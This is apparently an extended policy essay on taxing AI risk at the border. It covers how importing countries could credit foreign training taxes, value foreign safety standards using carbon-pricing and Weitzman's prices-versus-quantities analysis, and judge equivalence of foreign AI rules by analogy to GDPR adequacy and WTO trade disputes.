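Since 2022 the American rules have also included an attribution requirement. To earn a credit, a foreign tax on a non-resident company's services must be based on activities in the taxing country or on services performed there, and the location of customers can't be a significant factor. In two of the regulation's examples, a country taxes foreign suppliers of electronic services on a share of their net income equal to the share of their users who live there. Neither tax earns a credit, although both allow for costs.

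The US Treasury justified its nexus requirement for foreign tax credits by saying that countries in search of revenue had "chosen to abandon international norms" to tax digital companies, as quoted in Tax Notes, a tax news service. The requirement also disqualified many ordinary taxes that countries withhold from payments for services performed outside their borders, according to International Tax Review's *New regulations apply nexus rule restricting eligibility for US foreign tax credits*.

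The government then partly retreated. The IRS's *Temporary Relief Under Sections 901 and 903 of the Internal Revenue Code* (2023) let companies temporarily return to the older rules but kept digital services taxes on gross revenue ineligible for credit. A second notice extended the relief until the government withdraws or changes it, the accounting firm EY (2023) reported. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Makes Tracking Foreign Digital Taxes Harder. Here's What to Do* (2026) was still advising companies in February to compare the two sets of rules and choose the better one.

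An importing country that drafts a broad test to deny credit for one unwelcome foreign tax could make the same mistake. It would be safer to list the harms its own charge covers and credit any foreign tax that covers the same harms.

American officials may also dislike the next step in an AI credit, which is to divide a tax among countries by where the customers are. But this step has a different purpose from the attribution requirement, which limits which countries' taxes on a company's income the United States will credit. The AI credit would divide up a tax that the developer has paid to its own government.

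### Dividing one tax among many markets

The calculation continues the example of a foreign developer that sells €500 million of AI services in the importing country and owes a 4% charge, or €20 million. The developer sells €3 billion worldwide in one year. All figures are invented. To keep things simple, the whole charge covers loss of control, with victims counted worldwide.

The exporting country taxes the training run €60 million and refunds 40%, or €24 million. The developer has therefore effectively paid €36 million. The importing country accounts for €500 million of the €3 billion in sales, or one sixth, so one sixth of the tax belongs to it:

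credit = €36 million × (€500 million ÷ €3 billion) = €6 million

The developer still owes €20 million − €6 million = €14 million.

Without attribution, the developer would claim the whole €36 million. This is more than the €20 million charge, so it would owe nothing. It could then present the same receipt in every other market. Suppose its sales consist of €500 million in each of six importing countries, all with a 4% charge:

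| Rule in all six countries | Credit per country | Still due per country | Total the developer pays, including the training tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | €0 | €20 million | €156 million |
| Credit with attribution | €6 million | €14 million | €120 million |
| Credit without attribution | €20 million | €0 | €36 million |

With attribution, the developer pays a total of 4% of its worldwide sales, the same rate as a domestic competitor. Without it, the developer pays 1.2%, and the six countries give up €120 million of revenue for a tax of €36 million.

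The importing country must also subtract compensation that is less visible than a refund, as with carbon prices. The American rules give no credit for foreign tax that the foreign government uses to subsidize the taxpayer, a related company or a business partner, if the subsidy depends on the amount of the tax or on its base. In one of the regulation's examples, a country takes 30% of the interest that foreign lenders receive and pays local borrowers 20% of the same interest, so two thirds of the tax earns no credit. By the same logic, free electricity worth 40% of the training tax would reduce the €60 million to €36 million, just as a cash refund does. The American rule does not cover a general grant that the government calculates without reference to the tax. An importing country might also want to subtract grants that are open only to companies paying the training tax.

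### Complications in the calculation

A developer pays the training tax before it knows what the model's sales will be. If it expects €3 billion in sales over the model's lifetime, the €36 million tax comes to 1.2% of sales, and each importing country credits 1.2%. If sales reach €6 billion, the tax is only 0.6% of sales, and the countries will have credited €72 million for a €36 million tax. If the developer expects €6 billion but a rival's better model stops its sales at €3 billion, the countries credit 0.6%, and the developer recovers only €18 million of the tax.

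A developer will probably prefer a low sales forecast, because it brings the credit forward. The importing country could start from a cautious figure and correct the credit each year as sales come in. The US already requires companies to recalculate their credits when a foreign tax turns out lower than they claimed, and corrections for sales could work the same way. Failed training runs are harder to credit because they have no sales. It would be reasonable to spread their tax over the developer's other models, since sales of those models have to pay for the failures too.

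The country should allocate the foreign tax by the same measure it uses to set the border charge, which makes free services fairly simple to handle. If the charge is a percentage of revenue, free use incurs no charge and needs no credit. If the charge is based on tokens, free use does incur a charge, so the country must allocate the foreign tax by tokens too. Bundled services require more judgement. If an office software package includes an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of the subscription price is AI revenue.

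Importing countries would also have to agree on a common measure for dividing the tax. Suppose a developer sells in only two countries. The first accounts for 60% of its revenue and 30% of its users, and the second for 40% of its revenue and 70% of its users. If the first country divides the €36 million tax by revenue and the second by users, they credit 60% and 70% of it, or €46.8 million altogether. If they swap measures, they credit only €25.2 million. Even with one measure, locating customers is difficult. Bloomberg Tax warns that none of the usual indicators, including billing address, user location and IP address, reliably shows where the income-earning activity takes place. Billing addresses would probably be accurate enough for consumers. But a multinational that buys AI for forty countries through one office would have to report where its staff use it.

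Faivre and Cen note that most AI products go through several layers of training, often at different companies. Suppose a second company pays the original developer a €20 million licence fee and builds a service that earns €100 million in the importing country. If the original developer's €3 billion of sales includes the licence fee, the fee contains 1.2% of €20 million in tax, or €240,000. The second company owes €4 million at the border and can subtract that €240,000, along with its share of any tax on its own training. Applying 1.2% to its full €100 million of sales would credit five times as much tax as the fee contained. The original developer must also give up its own claim to the €240,000.

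This method does not work for models that anyone can download for free. The original developer may have paid a large training tax, but no licence fee shows how much of it to attribute to each later product. Refusing credit disadvantages companies that sell services based on free models. Granting it would require a rule for dividing the tax among thousands of users, many of whom run the model on their own computers, where, as *Position* concedes, auditors have no good way to observe them. Refusing credit seems the lesser problem, at least at first.

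The credit should also be no larger than the charge. If the exporting country taxed the training run €180 million and refunded nothing, the importing country's one-sixth share would be €30 million. The charge is €20 million, so if the importing country paid out the other €10 million, it would be refunding a tax that another government collected. This cap should apply separately to each kind of harm. If loss of control accounts for €15 million of the charge and misuse for €5 million, the credit for the training tax should stop at €15 million, and the €5 million for misuse should remain due however high the training tax is.

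Finally, the developer has to prove what it paid. This is easier than for carbon in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models and each makes a small number of large payments. A tax assessment, a bank record and a statement of refunds would prove most of this. Sales figures are harder to prove because large technology companies may not report AI revenue separately, let alone by country, and may regard the breakdown as a trade secret. Bloomberg Tax recommends that companies keep cloud invoices, agreements between their subsidiaries and records of the regions where their cloud services run. An auditor could compare these with the shares the developer claims. The importing countries should also keep a joint record of claims, since no single country can see whether a developer's shares add up to more than 100%.

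Token taxes would be harder to verify because providers can misreport token counts, and *Position* says no reliable outside check exists yet. But a credit depends more on the tax paid than on the number of tokens, so a provider that hides tokens from its own government pays less tax and earns less credit.

A developer could also overpay the foreign tax on purpose. If every market credits that tax, the developer has little reason to claim a deduction its home government offers. Under the American rules, a company gets no credit for tax it could have avoided through a reasonable reading of foreign law or a practical appeal. An AI credit should have the same limit.

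### Who should hold the revenue?

The €6 million credit leaves money with the exporting country even though some of the people at risk live in the importing country. Which government gets the money matters for compensation, although neither has to pay victims. Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue reaches the people harmed only if the law reserves it for them.

A generous credit for training taxes also raises a question of fairness, because it would return some of the revenue from taxing use to the developers' home countries. *Position* notes that most frontier developers are in a handful of rich countries, above all the United States and China, and it supports taxing use partly so that other countries share in the revenue.

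The importing country has the stronger claim to revenue for harm that happens where people use a service, because its residents may have no other practical source of compensation. Tran recounts how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The suit didn't go ahead, but it would have raised difficult questions about which country's courts and law applied. A foreign training tax wouldn't reduce the part of the charge that covers this kind of harm, so the importing country would keep that money to compensate its residents.

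Crediting a foreign token tax on exports is more awkward. The tax may deserve credit because the developer has already paid for misuse, but the exporting country has the revenue while the victims live in the importing country. The importing country could grant the credit and the exporting country could pass on the same amount to it. The developer would then pay once, and the money would go to the country where the victims live. However, the exporting government would gain less from the tax and might decide not to adopt it.

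The revenue would be far too small to compensate for a catastrophe. A charge that brings in €20 million a year would take 2,000 years to raise the €40 billion that the accident in Section 1 would cost outsiders. Tran looks to nuclear power, where private insurance covers accidents up to a ceiling and governments often cover losses above it, and considers international funds that pool the risk. But Tran doubts whether taxpayers should back the risks of a private technology, expects rivalry between governments to make cooperation difficult, and does not propose a particular institution. A fund might work for an accident that left most countries unharmed and able to contribute, but it would be of little use after a loss of control that harmed everyone.

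For this kind of harm, the money is better spent on prevention, and the exporting country has a reasonable claim to revenue used that way because it has legal authority over the developers and supervising them well would protect people everywhere. Faivre and Cen suggest spending AI taxes on evaluation tools, incident reporting and audits. The importing country could grant the credit only if the exporting country spends at least the credited amount on such work, but it would struggle to show that the exporting government wouldn't have spent the money anyway.

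## How can a safety rule be compared with a tax?

When crediting a foreign tax, the importing country can start from what the developer paid, but a safety standard creates no tax payment to start from. A developer under a standard pays only for its safety measures, while a developer that owes an AI risk tax also pays tax on its residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains after those measures.

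Suppose a foreign developer's model would cause €100 million of expected harm in the importing country if the developer took no precautions. The exporting country has no AI risk tax, but its safety standard costs the developer €15 million to meet and cuts the expected harm to €40 million. The developer sells the model only in the importing country, which taxes its own developers on all the expected harm they cause. All the figures about AI in this section are invented.

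A domestic developer with the same model would take the same measures without any standard, because €15 million of spending saves it €60 million of tax. It would then owe €40 million, so its total cost would be €55 million. The foreign developer's total depends on how the importing country treats the standard:

| Treatment at the border | Border charge | Total cost, including €15 million for safety measures |
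|---|---|---|
| No recognition | €100 million | €115 million |
| Credit for the compliance cost | €85 million | €100 million |
| Charge on residual risk | €40 million | €55 million |
| Full exemption | €0 | €15 million |

The charge on residual risk puts the two developers on an equal footing. Full exemption gives the foreign developer a €40 million advantage and removes its reason to do more than the standard requires. If a further measure cost €3 million and avoided €5 million of harm, a developer that pays for residual risk would adopt it and an exempt developer would not. Exemption can be defended on the ground that the exporting government has judged the remaining risk acceptable, but most of the people who bear that risk may live in the importing country, whose government has decided that developers should pay for it.

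Crediting the compliance cost is the worst guide to safety, although it looks like the natural counterpart of crediting a tax. The developer still pays for the €60 million of harm it prevented, less the €15 million it spent. A wasteful developer that spent €30 million on the same reduction would owe €70 million, while an efficient one that spent €5 million would owe €95 million. If the developer sold the model in several countries, those countries would also have to divide the €15 million among themselves, as with the training tax in section 3.

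### When the tax base already reflects the standard

Suppose the importing country sets its charge by measured risk. An evaluator examines the model with its safety measures in place and estimates €40 million of expected harm, so the developer owes €40 million. The standard has already lowered the bill by €60 million. If officials also subtracted the compliance cost, the developer would owe €25 million, which is €15 million less than its domestic competitor owes. If they instead subtracted the €60 million of avoided harm again, it would owe nothing.

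The EU's carbon charge works in much the same way. It gives no credit for emission standards, but Boute (2024), in *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries*, argues that it recognises them implicitly because it applies to a plant's actual emissions. If a foreign efficiency rule forces a steel plant to cut its emissions from 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel to 1.5, the importer needs a quarter fewer certificates, even without a credit. This recognition disappears when the importer uses default emissions, which are the same however clean the plant is.

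A charge on revenue has no such mechanism. If the developer earns €2.5 billion in the importing country, a 4% charge comes to €100 million with or without the safety measures. The country has to deduct €60 million separately to reach the right charge of €40 million, which is the same as cutting the rate from 4% to 1.6%.

Domestic developers with the same safety measures must get the adjustment too. Otherwise a domestic developer with equal sales would pay €100 million in tax while its foreign competitor pays €40 million, and it would have no tax reason to spend the €15 million on safety. So the importing country has to build safety into its domestic tax first and then apply the same schedule to foreign suppliers.

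The right adjustment also depends on what precautions the government assumed when it set the rate. The 4% rate fits a developer that takes none. If the typical domestic developer with the same sales already holds its expected harm to €70 million, a 2.8% rate makes more sense. The foreign developer then owes €70 million before any adjustment, and a €30 million reduction brings that to €40 million. Subtracting the full €60 million would count the typical precautions twice. A developer that takes no precautions should pay €30 million more than the standard rate, which governments may find harder to enact than a discount.

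A developer from a country without a standard should be treated the same way if it voluntarily takes the same measures. It leaves the same €40 million of expected harm, so there's no good economic reason to charge it more. The adjustment should therefore depend on the measures a developer has taken. A foreign standard matters because it is evidence of those measures, and that evidence is stronger if the exporting country enforces its rules.

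### Measuring the harm

This comparison assumes that someone can distinguish an expected harm of €40 million from one of €10 million or €400 million. Without a long accident record, evaluators must rely on tests, which give only very loose limits on the rate of rare failures. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per trial, at 95% confidence. Even if each trial represented a full year of use, the expected harm from an accident costing €40 billion could be anywhere from zero to €120 million a year.

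The adjustment to a revenue charge needs more information than a charge on measured risk. Evaluators can test the model that is on sale, with its safeguards, but the €100 million figure is for a version without safeguards that the developer never sold. The government may not need to put a euro value on the harm from either version if it can estimate the percentage by which the measures reduce harm. If the true figures were €10 million and €4 million, the 4% rate would be ten times too high for everyone, but a 60% reduction would still treat careful and careless developers correctly relative to each other.

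The percentage of misuse attempts that a safeguard blocks can overstate how much harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model. The ten that succeed probably come from the most skilled criminals, and if those ten account for half of the harm that all 100 would have caused, the safeguard reduces harm by only 50%. Adjusting the developer's border charge according to the percentage of attempts blocked would then make the adjustment far too large.

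Governments often choose a standard because the harm is hard to measure. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Recording how much pollutant seeps into the ground would be difficult or impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed a required technology. Similarly, an auditor can check whether an AI developer ran a required test or restricted access to its model much more easily than put a euro value on the remaining danger. An importing country that converts such a standard into euros has to do the measurement that the exporting government avoided.

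The domestic AI risk tax depends on the same kind of estimate, so a government confident enough to charge 4% has less reason to refuse a foreign developer an adjustment on the grounds that the estimate is too uncertain. But the tax rate is based on an estimate for the whole industry, in which errors about individual firms may cancel out. They can't cancel out in an adjustment, which depends on an estimate for one developer's safeguards, and each developer has an incentive to exaggerate theirs.

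### Four ways to value a standard

Economists distinguish between explicit and implicit prices. An explicit price is what a firm pays for each unit of harm it causes, such as a tax per tonne of carbon dioxide or the price of an emission allowance. The implicit price of a standard is its marginal compliance cost, which is the cost of avoiding the last unit of harm that the standard requires a firm to avoid. No one charges firms this price, so officials have to estimate it from the costs of the measures firms take to comply.

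Suppose the foreign standard in the €100 million case requires three measures:

| Measure | Cost | Expected harm avoided | Cost per euro of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening customers | €2 million | €30 million | 7 cents |
| Testing before release | €5 million | €20 million | 25 cents |
| Guarding the model against theft | €8 million | €10 million | 80 cents |

The average compliance cost is €15 million ÷ €60 million, or 25 cents per euro of harm avoided. This is probably the easiest figure for a government to get, because developers keep records of what they spend. But developers may disagree about what counts as safety spending. For example, hiring engineers to stop a model from giving wrong answers improves the product as well as making it safer. A low average cost can mean either a weak standard or an efficient developer.

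The implicit price is 80 cents, the cost of the most expensive measure per euro of expected harm avoided, and it is a better indicator of how strict the standard is. A tax of one euro per euro of expected harm would lead the developer to take all three measures, since each costs less than the tax it saves. If the standard required only customer screening, its implicit price would be 7 cents, far below the one-euro tax.

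The implicit price is a poor measure of what the developer has paid. A foreign tax of 80 cents per euro would have collected €32 million on the remaining €40 million of expected harm. If the importing country credited the standard as though it were that tax, the developer would owe only €8 million at the border, while a domestic developer with the same safeguards pays €40 million. The foreign developer would be credited with €32 million that it never paid.

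Campbell and Pizer's *Border Carbon Adjustments without Full (or Any) Carbon Pricing* (2021) examines how a country could charge imports for carbon if its own policy relies on standards. They say that the price should reflect the cost of the last tonne avoided, not the average cost. But the border charge must first exempt part of the emissions, because a standard lets domestic firms emit that part for free. By the same reasoning, full exemption would be right for AI if the importing country used the same safety standard at home and had no AI risk tax. Its own developers would pay nothing on their residual risk, so foreign developers should pay nothing either.

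Harm avoided gives the correct charge of €40 million, but it is the hardest measure to estimate. A government could instead give a fixed discount to every developer that meets a recognised standard. With a 30% discount, the developer in the example would owe €70 million. Officials would only need to check compliance, which suits AI standards well, but a rule that cuts harm by 5% would earn the same discount as one that cuts it by 60%. Several levels of discount could reduce this problem, though developers just below each threshold would then lose a lot of money over a small difference in safety.

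A fixed discount seems the most practical choice for now. It should start low, because a discount that is too large leaves developers underpaying for real danger and is politically hard to withdraw. Developers who believe their safeguards justify a larger discount could pay for an individual evaluation. If the tax base already makes an allowance for the same measures, the discount should replace it. Domestic developers should qualify for the discount on the same terms.

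### Prices and quantities when costs are uncertain

It is tempting to treat a standard as a second-rate version of a tax. Weitzman's paper, which economists still use to decide between taxes and limits, gives little support for that view. He starts with a government that knows everything. Let q be the amount of safety, B(q) its benefit to society and C(q) its cost to the firm. The best amount, q*, is where one more unit of safety costs exactly what it is worth:

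B′(q*) = C′(q*)

The government can order q* directly, or it can set a price equal to B′(q*), and the firm will choose q* itself. A tax on harm acts as such a price because the firm pays less tax for each unit of safety it adds.

The two policies differ when the government is unsure of the costs. Pizer writes in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that a price control fixes the marginal cost of compliance and leaves the level of compliance uncertain, while a quantity control does the reverse. In Weitzman's model, the government chooses its policy before it knows the true costs. Marginal cost then exceeds its expected value by a, which is negative when costs are low and has mean zero and variance σ². Under a standard, the firm still supplies the required amount of safety. Under a price, it supplies a ÷ C″ less than expected, or more if a is negative, where C″ is the rate at which marginal cost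 rises as safety increases. B″, which is negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes as safety increases.

This flexibility has an advantage and a disadvantage. The firm avoids safety measures when they are unexpectedly expensive and takes more when they are cheap, which is worth σ² ÷ 2C″ on average. But the amount of safety now varies, and a shortfall does more damage than an equal surplus does good. Weitzman adds the two effects to get the expected advantage of prices over quantities, Δ:

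Δ = σ²B″ ÷ 2C″² + σ² ÷ 2C″

Because B″ is negative, Δ is positive when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve. A price is then better than a standard, and the reverse is true when the marginal benefit curve is steeper.

Whether a tax or a standard is better can depend on how quickly marginal benefit falls. Suppose marginal cost rises by €2 million with each unit of safety, so C″ = 2, and the estimate of marginal cost is off by €2 million in either direction, so σ² = 4. Under a tax, the firm supplies one unit too few or one too many. If marginal benefit falls by €1 million per unit, Δ = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the tax is better by €0.5 million on average. If it falls by €6 million per unit, Δ = −3 + 1 = −2, and the standard is better by €2 million on average.

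The benefit of preventing one more fraud probably changes little as more are prevented, because each is worth about as much to prevent as the last. For theft of a dangerous model, the benefit of more security may change sharply. Security that is nearly good enough to keep out a capable thief could be worth little, while slightly better security could prevent the whole loss. Further improvements would then add almost nothing. Weitzman's examples of sharply changing benefits include a level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. A country that taxes fraud risk but sets a strict security standard for its most capable models might be choosing well in both cases.

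The formula omits uncertainty about the benefits because Weitzman finds that it damages taxes and standards equally, provided that costs and benefits vary independently. This matters for AI, where the harm is even less certain than the cost of preventing it. If safety tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable, standards gain an advantage, because a taxed firm would cut back on safety just when it is most valuable. This may well be true of AI, since a more capable model could be both harder to secure and more dangerous if something goes wrong.

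A price also has an advantage when many firms have different costs, because the firms that can reduce harm at the lowest cost make most of the reductions. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar technology, so this advantage is probably smaller than it is for carbon. It is hard to conclude much more from the formula, because Weitzman derives it for small uncertainties and nobody has measured these slopes for AI.

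Two countries can therefore have good reasons to handle the same risk differently. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the model to jurisdictions that pollute one another and act strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each does best by applying the original test to its own costs and benefits. An importing country that accepted only taxes would be asking some governments to choose the worse policy for their circumstances. But the result concerns how much safety each policy produces, so it doesn't justify exempting a developer from paying for the harm that remains.

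A comparison that looked exact in advance can also fail if costs turn out differently than expected. Suppose that guarding the model against theft costs €16 million instead of the expected €8 million. A taxed domestic developer drops the measure, because it would avoid only €10 million of harm. It spends €7 million on the other two measures and pays €50 million in tax, a total of €57 million. The foreign developer's standard still requires all three measures, so it spends €23 million and pays €40 million at the border, a total of €63 million. The border charge is still correct, and although the foreign developer could fairly complain about the extra €6 million, it should complain to its own government, whose rule requires a measure that costs more than it saves.

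### What climate policy has done with the same question

According to Boute, the European Commission defended crediting only explicit carbon prices by citing "conceptual difficulties" in equating carbon prices with other regulation. Many analysts agree that the comparison would be hard. Officials would have to decide which policies count, since a rule against local air pollution may also reduce carbon emissions. They would then have to estimate what a plant would have emitted without each rule, and exporting countries would dispute the answers. European steelmakers have a commercial reason to support the narrow approach. SteelOrbis reports that, in the consultation on the deduction rules, many of them wanted the EU to deduct only costs that are explicit, verifiable and actually paid, while most respondents from outside the EU wanted it to recognise a wider range of climate costs.

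The case against the EU's approach, which recognises only carbon prices, is mainly legal. Critics cited by Boute argue that a producer under a strict standard pays for carbon twice, once through compliance costs and again at the EU border. They also rely on a dispute about American restrictions on shrimp imports, in which the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country may require foreign measures "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, but may not insist on essentially the same programme without considering conditions abroad. The EU's approach comes close to insisting on the same programme.

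Boute replies that the charge on actual emissions already rewards effective standards, even though it ignores what they cost. He thinks the EU can justify leaving out the cost as long as no established method exists for converting it into a carbon price. He finds the EU's refusal to credit fuel taxes harder to justify, because international organisations already know how to convert those. The argument that the charge already rewards effective standards would apply to an AI border charge only if that charge were based on measured risk. If it were based on revenue, a developer could meet the strictest standard in the world and still owe the same amount, so the importing country could not claim that its charge implicitly recognised foreign standards.

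Whether a method exists for converting a rule into an equivalent tax depends on what one wants to compare. *A Framework for Comparing Climate Mitigation Policies Across Countries*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Black, Minnett and colleagues (2022), calculates a "carbon price equivalent" for 19 large economies. It projects emissions under existing policies, models the effect of new or tighter ones, and then finds the carbon price that would reduce emissions by the same amount. When every policy and target for 2030 is counted, the equivalent price is above $150 per tonne in six countries and between $1 and $136 in the others. Counting only explicit carbon prices gives mostly modest figures, so a comparison that leaves out regulation would miss much of what these countries plan to do.

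Black and colleagues warn against using this method this way, although it seems to be what the EU lacks. Two policies that reduce emissions equally need not cost firms the same amount. Similarly, in the theft example, an implicit price of 80 cents describes the developer's incentive to be careful, but the developer still pays nothing on its remaining €40 million of harm. The IMF figures also assume that governments will meet their announced targets, which would be optimistic for a new AI law.

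*Working together for better climate action* (Garcia Huitron, Roaf and colleagues), a joint report by staff of the IMF, the OECD, the WTO and two other international bodies, distinguishes the price paid under a policy from the policy's effects. For a border charge, it looks at the carbon price effectively paid on a particular product. Under a tradable performance standard, a kind of baseline-and-credit system, every firm can face the same marginal price while average payments are often zero. The report accepts that models can also compare the effects of regulation, but cautions that the results depend on assumptions and are less transparent than observed prices. The OECD's own measure of carbon prices covers fuel taxes and emission allowances but not standards.

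The evidence on outcomes is more favorable to regulation. *What makes climate change mitigation policies work*, an OECD analysis of 336 estimates from 121 studies, finds that economic, regulatory and information-based policies reduce emissions about equally well. This is a good argument against treating standards as a lesser effort. The case for a common discount is weaker, because an earlier OECD review, *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, found that the effects of individual policies vary widely around a median reduction of about 5% a year. AI safety rules are too new to have a comparable record, so an importing country would have much less evidence for setting its discount.

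American proposals have put more weight on results. According to Dominioni and Esty (2023), the US government, unlike the EU, wanted border adjustments to consider a wide set of climate policies. Some bills in Congress avoid having to value those policies because they use emissions intensity, the emissions released per unit of product. Sandler, Jiang and Schrag compare three of these bills in *The Revenue Potential and Country Exposure of a U.S. Border Carbon Adjustment*. The 2023–2025 version of the Clean Competition Act would have charged domestic and foreign producers $55 for each tonne of carbon dioxide above a benchmark, initially the US industry average. If the benchmark for a product were 1.5 tonnes, a plant that emitted 2 tonnes would owe $27.50. A foreign standard that brought the plant down to 1.6 tonnes would cut the charge to $5.50, and the charge would be the same if a tax or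 a nearby hydroelectric dam had caused the reduction.

The benchmark exempts all emissions below it from the charge. This suits a country whose own firms don't pay for those emissions, as Campbell and Pizer's reasoning implies, but it would undercharge foreign developers if domestic ones paid an AI risk tax on all residual risk. An intensity charge for AI would also need a measure of harm per unit of service, which no meter provides.

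The Foreign Pollution Fee Act, introduced in the Senate in April 2025, uses a cruder method. It would sort imports into tiers by emissions intensity and charge a percentage of their customs value, with no matching tax on American producers. Sandler and colleagues calculate that the fee would be equivalent to about $1,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When domestic firms don't have to pay a charge, it can end up far from the harm it is supposed to reflect. Tiers would be easy to copy for AI because an official would only have to put each developer in a category.

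## How would a country decide that foreign safety rules are equivalent?

Before an importing country can give a discount for a foreign safety standard, it has to decide whether the standard is good enough. It can do this formally through an equivalence determination, a decision that another country's rules achieve a comparable result even if their wording differs. Governments already make such decisions about personal data, fishing and food. Courts and trade tribunals have rejected several of them, and their reasons are a good guide to what a decision about AI safety rules would need.

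### Equivalence, identical rules and mutual recognition

Two American laws on frontier AI show the difference between equivalent and identical rules. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that New York will give developers 72 hours to disclose a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. An importing country with a 72-hour rule would reject California's law at once if it insisted on identical rules. If it required only equivalence, it would first consider whether a report on the fifteenth day still leaves officials time to limit the damage, and it might still reject the law on safety grounds.

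Under mutual recognition, two governments agree to accept each other's approvals. Inside the EU, a firm that lawfully sells a product in one member state can generally sell it in the others, even where national rules differ. With an equivalence determination, the importing country can credit a foreign rule without getting anything in return, and it doesn't have to accept a weak rule to get its own developers a discount abroad. A more limited kind of mutual recognition covers only test results. Each government keeps its own rules but trusts the other's laboratories, much as countries in Christoph's permit scheme could accept one another's safety audits.

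### Personal data: protection that works in practice

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately. The Commission examines the country's laws, its regulators, the remedies available to individuals and the government's access to data.

The EU's Court of Justice held in October 2015 that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country may use different methods, but they have to work in practice. The case arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States.

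The Court then struck down Safe Harbour, a 2000 decision covering American companies that certified they followed a list of privacy principles. It accepted self-certification in principle, provided that somebody could detect and punish breaches. But it objected that American national security requirements took priority over the privacy principles, and that Europeans had no effective remedy when the US government used their data.

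The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The Court struck that down too, in July 2020, after a second case involving Schrems. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the official who handled Europeans' complaints couldn't bind the intelligence agencies. The Court allowed no transition period, so thousands of companies immediately had to find another legal basis for their transfers. A third arrangement followed in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

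An official who reads only the foreign safety rule could repeat the Safe Harbour mistake. A testing rule would not protect people when it matters most if a ministry could secretly exempt a model it wants released quickly. The Commission approved two arrangements that the Court rejected, and the value of transatlantic business very likely played a part. An authority judging a major trading partner's AI rules would face the same pressure, so the law should let courts review its decisions.

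"Essentially equivalent" is probably too strict a standard for an AI discount. The Commission uses it for a yes-or-no decision about a fundamental right. An importing country that gives a partial discount still collects the rest of the border charge, so it can recognise a rule that is only partly equivalent.

### Shrimp and turtles: different rules, comparable results

The dispute over American shrimp imports, mentioned in section 4, is closer to the border charge because the importing country was restricting trade. Since the late 1980s, the United States has required its shrimp boats to use turtle excluder devices, which let sea turtles escape from the nets, where they are likely to catch turtles. A law called Section 609 then banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the United States had certified the exporting country. A country could qualify if its fishing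 posed no threat to turtles. Otherwise it needed a programme comparable to the American one and a similar rate of accidental turtle catches, so in effect it had to require the device.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. According to *US Shrimp*, a journal article on the dispute, the United States didn't explicitly contest that the ban broke the basic rule against import restrictions. It relied on exceptions, including one for measures that conserve natural resources. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the law had a legitimate aim and was even-handed in principle. But the exceptions forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, and the United States lost on this point, according to the WTO's guide, *Understanding the WTO*.

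The United States kept the law but rewrote its guidelines. A country could now be certified without requiring the device if it showed that it enforced another programme that protected turtles comparably well. American officials had to take account of local fishing conditions. If an application looked likely to fail, they had to explain why, suggest improvements and consider new information.

Malaysia challenged the new version and lost. In *United States* (2001), the WTO Appellate Body contrasted it with the original measure, which had imposed "a single, rigid and unbending requirement" to adopt essentially the same programme. The new version required only a programme "comparable in effectiveness", which was flexible enough because exporting countries could choose one that suited their circumstances. The guidelines didn't need special provisions for Malaysia, which had never applied for certification.

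Before the first case, the United States had negotiated seriously with Caribbean and western Atlantic countries but not with the Asian exporters. In the same ruling, the Appellate Body held that the United States had to make comparable efforts to negotiate with each group. It did not have to reach an agreement with all of them, since that would have given each one a veto.

For AI, this suggests that an importing country may set the level of safety but should be open to different ways of reaching it. If its own law requires independent tests before a developer releases a model, it shouldn't automatically reject the rules of a country that instead licenses developers and inspects them throughout training. It can reject those rules if they achieve much less safety.

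### Food safety and professional licences

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement, goes further. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept a different foreign measure if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that it achieves the importing country's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must give reasonable access for inspections and tests. Under a later decision by WTO members, the importing country should explain the purpose of its measure, identify the risk and state the level of protection it wants.

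It makes sense for the exporting government to carry the burden of proof, because it knows its own system best, but the importing country has to state the target first. To use an invented figure, it could state that no more than 5% of expert attempts to extract dangerous biological instructions should succeed in a specified test. Real targets would be difficult to choose because experts still disagree about how to measure the danger of an AI model. Food agencies have an easier task because they can compare two batches of chicken by counting the bacteria in each.

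Under Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a country that authorises, licenses or certifies foreign service suppliers may accept qualifications they gained or standards they met elsewhere, but it does not have to. If it recognises these through an agreement, it must give other interested countries an adequate opportunity to join or to negotiate a similar one. If it acts alone, it must let other countries show that their standards deserve recognition too. It must not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

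Article VII was written with professionals such as accountants and engineers in mind, and it is doubtful that it applies to a border charge, which is a tax and not a licence. The importing country could strengthen the case that it applies by creating a safety certificate open to foreign and domestic developers, accepting compliance with foreign rules as one way to earn it, and giving every holder the discount. A WTO panel might still conclude that Article VII doesn't cover taxes.

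### The duty of equal treatment

Crediting one country's rules and not another's creates a legal problem even if the decision is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers from countries A and B each sell €500 million of AI services in the importing country and owe €20 million under the 4% charge. The importing country recognises A's safety law and gives A's developer a 30% discount, so that developer pays €14 million while B's still pays €20 million.

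B can rely on Article II of GATS, which requires each WTO member to treat services and suppliers from any member no less favourably than like services and suppliers from any other country. The importing country could reply that a model under a good safety law isn't "like" a model without one. This reply is risky because WTO tribunals pay close attention to whether services compete with each other, and customers may regard the two models as interchangeable.

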